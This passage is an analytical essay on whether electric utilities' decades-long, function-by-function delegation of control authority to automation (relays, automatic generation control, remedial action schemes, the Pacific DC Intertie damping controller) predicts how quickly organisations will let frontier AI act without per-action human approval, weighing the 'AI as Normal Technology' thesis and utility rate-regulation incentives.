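# Does the slow automation of electric utilities predict slow delegation of authority to frontier AI?

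## The forecast under test and the terms it needs

Electric utilities have used computers to help run their networks for decades, and people still make many of the decisions in their control rooms. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is much newer, but in some settings it already acts with less supervision than grid software does. For example, control-room software may calculate that a transmission line will soon overload and recommend opening a switch to reroute the power, but the switch stays closed until the operator accepts the recommendation. A coding agent is an AI model that writes software by acting through tools over many steps. If its user has turned off the approval prompts, it edits files and runs commands without anyone approving them first.

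The two cases differ in delegation of authority, which means letting a system act without a person approving each action. Some people expect AI to gain that authority about as slowly as grid software did. Others expect it much sooner in competitive, lightly regulated industries, where a developer can update the software overnight. We can use the utilities' history to judge this disagreement only if we know why they waited and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

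A utility generates electricity, carries it over high-voltage lines, delivers it to homes and firms, or does some combination of these. The wires store almost no energy, so production has to match consumption from one second to the next. When it doesn't, the frequency of the alternating current drifts from 50 or 60 cycles per second, and a large drift can knock power plants offline. The system operator (the organisation responsible for this balance, or the person on shift) also has to keep every line and transformer within its limits, with enough spare capacity that losing one doesn't make the others fail. The operator's main tool in the control room is an energy management system, software that gathers measurements from the network, estimates the network's current state, calculates what would happen if equipment failed, and sends some commands. Much of the person's remaining work is deciding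 which plant should produce more, which line can go out of service for repair, and which switches a crew may open and in what order.

### Four steps of authority

Engineers who study how people work with machines have graded how much authority the machines hold since the 1970s. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. The computer gives the human no help at the lowest level, and it decides everything and ignores the human at the highest. Four of the middle levels are enough to describe the authority given to automation in electric grids and to AI agents.

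| Step | What the system does | What the person does | Sheridan and Verplank's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Informs or recommends | Decides and acts | 2 to 4 |
| Acts after approval | Proposes an action and waits | Accepts or rejects each action | 5 |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces an action, then carries it out after a delay | Can veto it in time | 6 |
| Acts within limits and reports | Acts at once inside agreed bounds and reports afterwards | Sets the bounds, reads the reports, can withdraw the authority | 7, with the bounds added |

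The largest change is from "acts after approval" to "acts unless stopped", because the system no longer has to wait for an operator who is busy or asleep.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the ladder in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They pointed out that a machine can be at different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An energy management system collects and analyses measurements without approval, but an operator must approve the switching it recommends. A coding agent may likewise be allowed to read any file but need permission to delete one. The grid therefore has no single level of automation, and neither does AI.

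### Capability, use and delegation lag

Authority also differs from capability, which is what a system can do, and from use, which is how many people work with it and how much. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives examples of large gaps between these. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, so use was far behind capability. In medicine, an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who reads that opinion and then decides for herself is using the chatbot as an advisory tool, which gives it no authority, however common the practice becomes. Conversely, one programmer who lets an agent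 run unattended overnight has delegated a lot of authority but has almost no effect on adoption statistics.

Delegation lag is the time from a function's first working demonstration to its routine use without a person approving each action. In a hypothetical case, engineers show that software can reroute power around a fault. Utilities start consulting the software three years later, and seventeen years after that they let it operate the switches without approval. The delegation lag is twenty years, not three, because it measures only when the software gains authority to act.

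If a function still needs approval today, its lag has not ended, and we know only its minimum length. The starting date is also debatable, because a laboratory demonstration can precede one on a live network by years, and choosing the earlier date makes the lag longer. General-purpose AI further complicates the measure, because one model release can start the lag for many functions at once.

### The normal technology thesis

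The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. Combining the three makes the thesis harder to test, because people might not do what it prescribes.

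The prediction depends on distinguishing four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the social process through which adoption grows, sometimes with changes to firms, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so invention can speed up sharply without much changing the pace of diffusion.

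Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety already imposes such a limit for highly consequential tasks. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications in which organisations predict people's future behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these applications still use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because complex models are hard to test against every condition they will meet. A sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a maker of health-records software, looked accurate in internal tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is not yet known when a prediction would be useful. Regulators often enforce the limit,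 as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

This is good evidence about which methods organisations trust but weaker evidence about authority, because a plain regression that sets an insurance premium without human review has more authority than an elaborate model whose output a doctor may ignore. The self-driving car, another of their examples, is more relevant to authority. Developers needed data from real roads to improve the cars, and safety limited how much more driving each round of improvement could allow. This loop took over two decades, while a chess program completes its own in hours by playing against itself.

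The essay's separate claim about organisations covers tasks where mistakes do little harm. It holds that people have to change their habits and firms have to change their workflows, whatever the technology can do. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, though mostly so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those figures measure use, and they predate the spread of coding agents.

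The historical precedent for the organisational claim is the electric motor. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, compared the two technologies and found that the benefits of electrification hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Steam-age factories had driven their machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, and owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The gains came when owners laid out whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed whom they hired and how they trained them.

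In this account, the owners were waiting for a payoff, not for permission. David's study thus supports slow diffusion even where there is no gatekeeper (a person or body whose permission a system needs before it may act on its own). How far it supports slow delegation depends on what delegation requires. The factory is a fair model if a firm must rebuild its checks, records and lines of responsibility before it can let an AI system act, but a poor one if a user only has to change a setting.

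The normal technology thesis is less conservative about delegating authority than its reputation suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight that usually destroys much of the benefit of automation. They expect it to decay into rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and tightly restricted access, which is close to "acts within limits and reports". So the thesis could still hold in a world where AI agents seldom ask permission. Narayanan and Kapoor do predict that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone gives it consequential decisions. That implies a long delegation lag for dangerous functions and allows a short one elsewhere.

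The essay draws its electrical precedent from factories that bought power and doesn't discuss the people who ran the grid. Its closest remark is about nuclear reactors, where narrow automated tools handle the parts that need superhuman speed and people keep control of the whole. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which is stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident drawbacks. The argument from utilities extends their view, and it could be wrong without undermining the rest of their thesis.

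### Clarifications and objections

Many readers took "normal" to mean dull or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor used the guide to correct them. They restate the core of the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain runs from capability to social impact, and that many of the limits along it lie outside the AI system, where better technical design cannot remove them. People should not become more sympathetic to the thesis when a model disappoints, or less sympathetic when one impresses. They concede that this can sound almost tautological. A claim about how long it takes for particular functions to be given authority is easier to check.

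In a later interview, which Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely, and people to keep the rest because of "unknown unknowns". By that test, much routine grid control looks like an early candidate for delegation because engineers can write it down as equations and limits, while handling an unfamiliar emergency does not.

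The strongest published objection is to the choice of precedent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog essay, disputes that AI belongs in a class with electricity, because AI emulates human thought while earlier technologies complemented it. The essay also argues that a long run of false alarms about radical change cannot show that the next alarm is false. Even on speed, it rejects the usual comparison with personal computers in favor of smartphones, search and social media, which took off within years. It allows that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", but considers this beside the point because slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted".

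Institutional slowness is relevant to a forecast about authority because institutions grant authority. But the objection changes how to read the precedent. If the slowness came from the utilities rather than their software, it should recur where similar institutions adopt AI, and there is no reason to expect it anywhere else.

Another objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* (a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people), treats it as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the external bottlenecks would remain, though they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) again qualified his defense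 of the framework with "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

In a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), the two camps expect industries to hand over tasks to AI slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build what they need to use them. This forecast covers only the period before "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans. If someone develops and deploys such systems within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their "normal technology" view will have failed or stopped being useful. Both camps also advise against giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, but firms may ignore that advice.

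### The argument from the utilities

Set out in steps, the case for slow delegation runs as follows.

1. For many control functions, utilities had working software long before they let it act without per-action approval.
2. They waited mainly because of their circumstances: who gained and who paid, who could refuse permission, what rivals were doing, how changes reached the equipment, and what followed an accident.
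3. Those circumstances also hold, with similar force, where organisations use frontier AI.
4. Organisations will therefore take decades to let frontier AI act without per-action approval.

The argument could be wrong about the grid. Automatic generation control, the closed loop that adjusts power plants every few seconds, runs without anyone approving each adjustment, so "utilities delegate slowly" is true of some functions at most. An average across the fast and slow functions would describe neither. Operators may also have kept some decisions because they made them better than the software could. Those delays would be weak evidence about how slowly people will delegate to a system that is capable enough.

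Or the account of the grid may be right, but the causes it identifies may be absent in the case of frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect this for some uses of AI. They contrast transport, where people can readily trace an accident to a faulty product and the company's reputation suffers at once, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes AI adoption in software as "exceptionally rapid", in a sector with "very few regulatory barriers". They still expect engineers to decide what to build and to answer for what they deliver, with the agent doing most of the work in between. That leaves a lot of work in which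 an agent might act unasked.

If the third premise holds for a hospital but fails for a software company, the argument gives a different forecast for each rather than a single number of years for "AI". Even if the argument fails, delegation could still be slow, since AI may meet obstacles that utilities never had. Direct observation would help more than any precedent, but there is little of it. Narayanan and Kapoor count the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use of AI among the most critical gaps in current data.

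## How long each grid control loop took to close

Grid controls differ in whether they worked long before anyone let them act, which is the claim the argument from the utilities starts from. Some have acted on their own for as long as they have existed, one has been kept from doing so since the 1970s, and several have only ever supplied information.

### Governors and protective relays

A governor measures a generator's speed and admits more steam or water when the generator slows down. All the generators on a connected alternating-current network turn in step, so a power shortage anywhere slows all of them slightly, and their governors respond without instructions. Engineers set each governor to change output in proportion to the change in frequency, a setting called droop, so that plants across the network share the work. Steam engines had governors before there were power stations, and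 utilities adopted them with the engines, so nobody ever had to decide whether to delegate the task.

A protective relay measures the current in a line or transformer and, when it detects a short circuit, opens a circuit breaker to isolate the fault. A modern relay takes about 5 milliseconds to signal the breaker, according to Dagle and Schoenwald (2021), *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*, a review of automatic controls for the US Department of Energy. The breaker then opens within a few cycles of the current, each lasting a sixtieth of a second. A person would need about fifteen cycles just to react, and fault current that flows for too long destroys equipment, so having a person approve each breaker opening was never an option. Relays have been in use for almost a hundred years, according to Jay Giri's 2023 overview of grid control rooms. Utilities also wanted more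 speed because faster breakers made very-high-voltage lines practical in the middle of the twentieth century.

Automatic equipment also disconnects customers without an operator's approval. If several plants fail at once and the frequency keeps falling, emergency controls cut off blocks of customers in stages to keep the remaining plants from shutting down to protect their equipment. In North America, this starts before the frequency falls to 59 Hz. Disconnecting customers is drastic, and everyone affected notices, so high stakes alone did not keep the decision with human operators.

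When digital relays later replaced mechanical ones, they kept the authority to trip a breaker without an operator's command. The first digital relays imitated the magnet-and-spring devices they replaced, and manufacturers added fault location, self-diagnosis and remote changes of settings only afterwards.

### Automatic generation control

Governors stop a fall in frequency but cannot fully reverse it. A device that raises output only in proportion to the drop has to leave some of the drop in place. Governors also respond to other utilities' shortages, which pushes the flows between neighbours away from what they have agreed. Automatic generation control (AGC) corrects both errors, in a cycle that repeats every four to ten seconds:

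1. The energy management system collects the frequency and the power on every line that crosses the border of its balancing area, the territory in which one operator keeps supply and demand equal. North America has about 100 of these areas.
2. It combines the measurements into a single number, the area control error (ACE).
3. It divides the necessary correction among the plants that take part, with an eye to cost or to market results.
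4. It sends those plants their adjustments, and the next measurements show whether the error has shrunk.

The formula for the error is:

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the area's net export of power. B, the frequency bias, is the area's expected response to a frequency change of a tenth of a hertz, and the factor of 10 converts it to a full hertz. B is negative by convention because output rises when frequency falls.

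Suppose an area has agreed to export 500 MW and is exporting 520. The frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60, and B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz. The interchange term is 20 MW. The frequency term is −10 × (−50) × (−0.02), or −10 MW. ACE is therefore 10 MW, and the area lowers its generation by about that much.

The area should lower its generation even though the frequency is already low, because only 10 of the 20 extra megawatts are the help that its governors ought to be giving. The formula subtracts those 10, and the other 10 are the area's own surplus. If the network has only one other area, with the same B, that area is receiving 20 MW more than planned, so its ACE is −20 − 10 = −30 MW, and it raises generation by 30. Together the two areas add 20 MW, which is exactly the shortage that a frequency of 59.98 Hz indicates. Each area's computer works out its share from the frequency and the flows at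 its own borders, so the operators don't have to telephone each other.

The task suits a closed loop in other ways too. Each correction is small, and a mistake shows up in the next cycle. If communications fail altogether, plants stay at their last assigned output while the governors keep the system stable, though Dagle and Schoenwald warn that the risk grows if the failure lasts. People still set the schedules and choose which plants take part, so on the ladder of authority, AGC acts within limits.

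Operators once balanced the grid using telephones, hand-drawn charts and experience. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025), a history that draws on interviews with 41 power engineers, lists automatic load and frequency control among the jobs that computers were helping with by 1965. It does not give the date when this control first worked, so 1965 can serve as the end of the delegation lag, but the start is unknown.

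### Software that informs the operator

Most of the rest of the energy management system does not act on its own. Its base layer is supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which retrieves measurements every two to four seconds and lets an operator open a breaker or adjust a transformer from the control room. The operator still decides whether to do so. Computers were helping with this remote control by the late 1960s.

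The raw measurements can't be used directly in calculations because they arrive at slightly different times, some are wrong, and some substations send none. State estimation, which the engineer Fred Schweppe described in 1970, deals with this by fitting a mathematical model of the network to all the readings at once. It looks for the set of voltages that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. If one end of a line reports 100 MW and the other end 140, the program can usually identify the faulty meter from nearby readings. It typically runs every 10 to 30 seconds, and other programs use the result without anyone approving it first.

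Contingency analysis uses that estimate to calculate what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. It removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, recalculates the flows everywhere else, notes any overload, and repeats this for each item on a list that engineers drew up. It then ranks the failures by severity. Giri reports that control rooms typically keep one screen permanently on the results, and that the operators decide whether to act on them.

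Each item on the list needs its own calculation of the whole network's flows, which was too much for early computers. In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission in the Pacific Northwest, published a method that reduced the work. The calculation uses a table with a row and a column for every connection point on the grid. Most points connect directly to only a few others, so almost every entry is zero. In one modern test network with 25,000 points, 99.986% of the entries are zero. Tinney's method didn't store the zeros or calculate with them. Bruce Wollenberg, an engineer whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed, recalled that he and his colleagues wanted the method for real-time use and later installed it at several utilities, in a market that the 1965 blackout had enlarged. By the late 1970s contingency analysis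 was part of control-room software.

State estimation has no delegation lag because it doesn't propose actions for a person to approve. The function that might have gained authority is the one after contingency analysis, which Giri calls security enhancement. It works out corrective or preventive actions for the harmful contingencies and sends them to an operator, who may have to coordinate with neighbouring utilities and the people running power plants and substations before acting.

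### Remedial action schemes

Utilities did let equipment take drastic system-wide action where engineers could settle the response in advance. A remedial action scheme is an automatic response to a particular failure that engineers have already studied. The main example in Dagle and Schoenwald is the Pacific AC Intertie, a group of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. If one line fails while the group is carrying a lot of power southward, the flow can shift to weaker lines farther east and overload them. The scheme works as follows:

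1. Engineers simulate the failure under many conditions and work out how much generation and demand would have to go.
2. An assessment of current conditions determines which response to arm, meaning to make ready.
3. If the failure happens, substations signal a control centre, which at once commands hydroelectric plants in the Northwest to cut output and water pumps on the California aqueduct to stop.
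4. A giant resistor in Washington State can also switch on, typically for half a second, and absorb 1,400 MW so that the northern generators don't speed up too much.

People decide in advance how the scheme should respond, and the equipment then acts faster than they could. This lets the intertie carry more power, because without the scheme the operators would have to run it at a lower rating all the time in case a line failed.

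The weakness of pre-planned schemes is that somebody has to foresee the event. The list of possible failures and matching responses grows long, and conditions on the day may differ from those in the studies. Dagle and Schoenwald recommend research on schemes that would measure the strain between the two ends of a transmission path and respond in proportion, whatever its cause. These were still a proposal in 2021, although utilities had used pre-planned schemes for decades.

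### Is AGC the only closed loop?

Giri calls AGC "the only closed-loop application at the EMS", but market dispatch complicates that claim. Economic dispatch calculates which plants can meet demand most cheaply. Manufacturers offered digital programs for it by the mid-1950s, though small memories and slow processing limited their use. From the 1990s, restructuring split up many US utilities and created independent operators that run wholesale markets, in which software selects the cheapest combination of bids.

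Giri treats economic dispatch as part of AGC and says that some utilities have replaced it with a link to the market system, which sends new results about every minute for AGC to use in controlling the plants. The closed loop then carries out an economic choice between competing companies as well as a technical correction, which is more than its name suggests. Giri's statement still holds, because he counts dispatch as part of AGC. Operators differ in how closely a person checks each market result before it goes out, so market dispatch has no single step on the ladder.

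Many more closed loops operate outside the energy management system, including governors, relays, emergency load shedding and remedial action schemes. Dagle (2018), in *Synchrophasor Technology at BPA*, describes a newer one at Bonneville that takes measurements from several substations, assesses whether the voltage is at risk of becoming unstable, and switches equipment at multiple substations to support it, all in less than half a second. The regional reliability council approved it as a safety net, and it has been in service since April 2017. Giri's sentence is accurate about one software package but doesn't describe the grid as a whole.

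Dagle and Schoenwald classify grid controls differently. They describe most as either slow, system-wide and dependent on people, or fast, local and automatic. Few are both fast and system-wide, and the best-documented attempt to build such a control took more than forty years to reach a successful test.

### The Pacific DC Intertie controller

Since 1970, the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line, has connected Celilo in Oregon with Sylmar in southern California, 846 miles away. After upgrades it can carry 3,220 MW. When the parallel AC Intertie opened in the early 1970s, engineers saw generators in the north and south of the western network swinging against each other about once every three seconds, like heavy weights joined by a long spring. Swings that fade quickly do no harm, but if they grow, lines disconnect and the network can break up, as it did on 10 August 1996. *Real-Time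 Damping of Power Grid Oscillations Using Synchrophasor Feedback* (Schoenwald, 2019) shows that damping, a measure of how fast the swings fade, fell from 7.0% to 1.2% within minutes that day before the swings began to grow. Operators usually guard against this by sending less power down the lines than they could otherwise carry.

Electronics control the power on a direct-current line, so it can change much faster than the output of a power plant. Bonneville's engineers saw that they could vary the flow to oppose the swings. Their controller took the rate of change of power on the AC Intertie as its input. Their design paper, *Small-Signal Modulation of the Pacific HVDC Intertie*, reported considerable damping in simulations. They first tested the idea on the line itself in 1975.

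Accounts of what happened next disagree. In *Operating Experience with Modulation of the Pacific HVDC Intertie*, Cresap, Mittelstadt and colleagues (1978) reported that the system worked and was a key factor in raising the AC Intertie's rating above 2,100 MW. Almost four decades later, in *Design and Implementation of a Wide-Area Damping Controller*, Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues reviewed the old reports, interviewed the engineers in charge, and concluded that the strategy "did not become operational". The 1978 paper was written closer to the events, and the higher rating is hard to explain unless the controller ran. It probably operated for a time before Bonneville gave it up. If so, the line's operators delegated the authority and later took it back, and a single figure for delegation lag would not show that reversal.

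The later work better explains why the old design was unsafe. The controller measured power flow at one place, and that signal combined several swings. A correction timed for the main north–south swing was mistimed for a faster one between British Columbia and the United States, and made it worse. The signal also had a right-half-plane zero, which means that turning up the controller's strength eventually makes the loop unstable, so the engineers could not get more damping simply by using more power. According to Dagle and Schoenwald, tests in the 1980s again found a significant risk of harm under some conditions, and led to a recommendation to build a network of synchronised instruments across the system.

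Those instruments are phasor measurement units, which take readings many times a second and stamp each one with satellite time. Bonneville was an early adopter in the 1990s, but its original network was not reliable or secure enough for operating the grid. In 2010 it began investing in one that was, with duplicate instruments and communications. Bonneville had also reopened the damping question in 2007, and by 2013 its researchers could explain why the 1970s version had failed and show in simulation that measurements from two distant places would avoid the problem. Bonneville, Sandia National Laboratories and Montana Tech then built the controller. Its rule is short:

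change in power on the line = K × (frequency in the north − frequency in the south)

When the northern generators run faster than the southern ones, the line carries more power south, which slows the northern generators and speeds up the southern ones. With K at 12 MW per thousandth of a hertz, a frequency difference of five thousandths of a hertz adds 60 MW. The software capped the change at 125 MW in either direction, about 4% of the line's capacity.

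Much of the engineering went into stopping the controller from doing harm. The controller ran 16 versions of the calculation in parallel, each with a different pair of instruments, and switched between them if data went missing. Supervisory software checked the measurements and the state of the grid. If something went wrong, or an operator pressed the emergency button, the controller's contribution fell smoothly to zero.

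The first closed-loop test took place on 29 September 2016. The team used Bonneville's giant resistor to jolt the network, once with the controller off and once with it on. Damping of the main swing was 11.2% without the controller and 15.7% with it, and damping of the other swings improved slightly. Tests in 2017 and 2018 gave similar results, but also showed that the controller could slightly amplify disturbances that repeated three to five times a second. The researchers thought this was of little concern because such disturbances don't travel far.

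From 24 May to 21 June 2018 the controller ran day and night with no member of the project team at Celilo. Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues (2019), in *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary*, report that they cut its range for this run from ±125 MW to ±25 MW, less than 1% of the line's capacity. It responded correctly to the three disturbances they describe in detail, without harmful side effects, but had too little power to improve the damping much. The run therefore tested whether the controller could safely be left unattended, and gave only weak evidence about the benefit of leaving it unattended permanently.

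The controller does not appear to have entered permanent service. In slides from October 2018, Dagle called the trial a 30-day run and said Bonneville was considering commercialisation. In March 2019 Schoenwald, who led the project, said the team was working with a software firm to make the code robust enough for a substation and that two equipment makers were interested. The final report that May still described permanent operation as a future possibility. Writing together in 2021, Schoenwald and Dagle described damping by this method as technologically feasible but did not say that anyone was using it routinely.

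Bonneville's voltage scheme entered service midway through these trials, so the agency was not opposed to fast automatic action over a wide area. However, the voltage scheme switches equipment when it detects a risk, while the damping controller would continuously adjust a major line and could affect swings across the whole western network. This difference may have made the controller harder to approve, but the published accounts do not give a reason.

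### What the dates support

The table gives the delegation lag of each function. "Undated" marks an event for which none of these engineers or historians gives a year.

| Function | First working demonstration | Routine use | Authority now | Delegation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors | Undated, before power stations | From the early power stations | Acts within limits | Effectively none |
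| Protective relays | Undated | For almost a century | Acts within limits | Undated |
| AGC | Undated | By 1965 | Acts within limits | Undated |
| Remote switching (SCADA) | Undated | Computer-assisted by the late 1960s | Carries out an operator's command | Not applicable |
| State estimation | Undated, described in 1970 | By the end of the twentieth century | Informs | Not applicable |
| Contingency analysis and corrective advice | Late 1970s for the analysis, undated for the advice | In control rooms, as advice | Advises | Not ended: about 45 years by 2023, if the analysis is the start |
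| Remedial action schemes | Undated | For decades | Acts within limits once armed | Undated |
| Economic and market dispatch | Mid-1950s for digital calculation | Calculation by 1965, markets from the 1990s | Results feed AGC, with varying human review | Undated |
| Bonneville voltage control | Undated | April 2017 | Acts within limits | Undated |
| Pacific DC Intertie damping | 1975 with a local signal, 2016 with distant ones | Possibly for a time in the 1970s, no sign of it since | Tested only | Not ended: by 2021, 46 years from the first date or 5 from the second |

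The record does not establish that utilities typically wait decades. Only two rows show a long wait with a firm starting date, and in one of them, choosing a different starting date cuts the wait from 46 years to 5. Most of the functions that now act alone have no known starting date, so their waits could have been short or long.

The order in which the loops closed is clearer. Controls that had to act faster than a person could react tended to close early, and decisions that involved weighing one risk against another stayed with operators. But the need for speed was not enough by itself, since the loop on the Pacific DC Intertie stayed open for decades even though no operator could reverse the flow every second or two. It also helped governors and relays that the measurement they needed was available at the machine. AGC runs at a pace that people could roughly match, but it closed anyway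 because a formula could express the whole task. For remedial action schemes, engineers worked out the responses in advance.

### Caution, or missing parts?

The damping controller's delay is weak evidence of caution, because most of it came from engineers lacking synchronised measurements and, until about 2013, a good explanation of what had gone wrong. Between 1975 and 2016 nobody had a version that was both effective and safe. The team at Celilo did test cautiously, cutting the controller's range to a fifth before letting it run unattended, but the unattended run came less than two years after the first closed-loop test.

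Limits in computing and theory also explain much of the delay in the control room. Utilities did not finish replacing analog computers with digital ones until the mid-1980s, partly for economic reasons. The models could also be wrong. Simulations had shown Sweden's grid as stable before a voltage collapse blacked out the country in 1983, so software acting on those simulations would not have intervened. Cohn and colleagues found that engineers had to develop new theory before faster computers could help with voltage collapse, and that computation had caught up by the end of the 1980s. However, their sources were engineers interviewed for a project about algorithms, who may remember technical obstacles better than managers' reluctance.

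Some of the remaining difficulty is also technical. Dagle and Schoenwald think the hardest part of fast system-wide control is designing it to behave well in new circumstances, including a failure of its own communications. An operator who keeps a decision instead of automating it because they doubt the software can handle such cases might reconsider if the software improved.

Utilities may also have had little need for automatic switching. Giri estimates that an operator's work is routine and uneventful 90% of the time. Automatic switching would save little labour in those hours if the operator had to be there for emergencies anyway. By contrast, relays made higher-voltage lines practical, and remedial action schemes let existing lines carry more power.

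Missing technology cannot explain all of the delay. Control rooms have had digital computers and contingency analysis since the 1980s, but an operator still decides what to do about the results. The damping controller had passed its main tests by the summer of 2018 but was still not in routine use three years later. Caution, cost and a lack of benefit could have caused these later delays.

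## What a utility gains and loses by automating

Whether a utility benefits from automating a decision depends on who receives the savings. Most US utilities are local monopolies, and a regulator sets their prices based on their costs, so customers eventually get most of the savings when a utility cuts costs. If the automation fails, shareholders may have to pay. This imbalance could have kept operators in charge even where software was good enough to take over some of their decisions.

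### How a regulated utility earns money

Companies that belong to private investors serve three quarters of US customers. A state commission gives each company a monopoly in its area and sets its prices in a proceeding called a rate case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, describe how this works:

1. The utility submits its proposed spending, for example for the next three to five years.
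2. The commission decides which costs are prudent, meaning that a careful company would incur them. It can refuse to let customers pay for the rest.
3. It adds a return on the rate base, which is all the capital the utility owns, from power lines to repair trucks. A utility with $10 billion of capital and an allowed return of 8% may collect $800 million a year for its lenders and shareholders.
4. It sets prices to cover the total. Most costs come from a single "test year" and stay in the prices until the next rate case, though a few update automatically.

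Suppose new software cuts the cost of running a control room by $1 million a year. Until the next rate case, prices still include the old cost and shareholders keep the $1 million. After that, prices fall and customers get the saving. If the next case is three years away and the software lasts twenty, shareholders keep 15% of the total savings. Their share rises to about 26% if future savings are discounted at 8% a year, because shareholders get the earliest years. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities put off new cases while their allowed return is favourable, and a utility could do the same to keep a saving for longer.

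Shareholders can lose more if automation fails than they gain if it succeeds. If the software causes an outage, the commission may decide that buying it was imprudent and bar the utility from recovering any of its cost from customers. Shareholders don't face this risk with an operator's salary, which customers pay as an ordinary expense.

### The case for preferring equipment

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that this kind of regulation also distorts what utilities buy. If the allowed return is higher than the return investors require, a utility profits from owning more capital, even when a cheaper method would do the same job.

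Suppose a transmission path is full. The utility can build a new line for $100 million or install $5 million of automatic controls that get the same capacity out of the existing lines. If the allowed return is one percentage point above the cost of capital, the new line earns shareholders an extra $1 million a year and the controls earn them $50,000. The controls are better for customers, but the utility has a reason to build the line.

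This argument predicts slow adoption only of automation that replaces a larger investment. Relays and control-room computers are capital too, so a utility earns a return on them. Yet utilities have installed plenty of automation that does replace larger investments, such as remedial action schemes, which let existing lines carry more power.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether the effect is real. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, lists four studies from the 1970s that found a bias toward capital. A Caltech working paper, *Has the Averch-Johnson Effect Been Empirically Verified?* (posted in 2017), modified the method of one earlier study and found no bias. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used much more data, from four decades of rate cases. They estimate that when the gap between the allowed return on equity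 and its actual cost widens by one percentage point, a utility owns 3–4% more capital.

That effect is modest and showed up more in local distribution networks than in transmission, where most of the control-room decisions discussed here arise. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also point out that other problems, such as permitting, lead utilities to invest too little. The Averch-Johnson effect may have made some utilities less interested in cheap controls, but it is too small to explain decades of delay.

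Shareholder incentives, which people usually blame for slow automation, cannot explain the long wait for the damping controller on the Pacific DC Intertie, the best-documented delay in grid control. The Bonneville Power Administration, which developed the controller, is a federal agency with no shareholders.

### A rule for delegating

A simple inequality shows how the savings and the losses combine. A firm lets a system act without approval when

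rB − C > l·p·L

- B is the yearly saving from removing the approval step.
- r is the share of that saving the firm keeps.
- C is the yearly cost of proving the system safe, including tests and monitoring.
- p is the added chance each year of a serious failure.
- L is the total loss from such a failure, whoever suffers it.
- l is the share of the loss that the firm bears.

The left side is what the firm gains in a year, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. Dividing both by l·L gives the highest risk the firm will tolerate:

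p* = (rB − C) / (l·L)

If rB is less than C, p* is negative, and the firm keeps the person even if the software never fails. Greater reliability then helps only if it also makes safety cheaper to prove. But if automation prevents failures, p is negative, and delegation can pay even if it saves no labour. Protective relays are an example, because equipment would burn out before a person could react.

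For everyone affected as a group, the highest acceptable risk of failure is (B − C)/L, because all of the saving and all of the loss count. A firm will accept more risk than this when its share of the net saving is larger than its share of the loss. The rule is crude because it assumes that all failures are the same size and that the firm cares only about average outcomes. A firm that feared bankruptcy would accept less risk.

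The three cases below are illustrations with invented numbers. In each, B is $10 million and C is $1 million.

| | Utility | Software firm | Firm whose failures hurt outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of saving kept (r) | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Total loss (L) | $2 billion | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Share of loss borne (l) | 25% | 80% | 2% |
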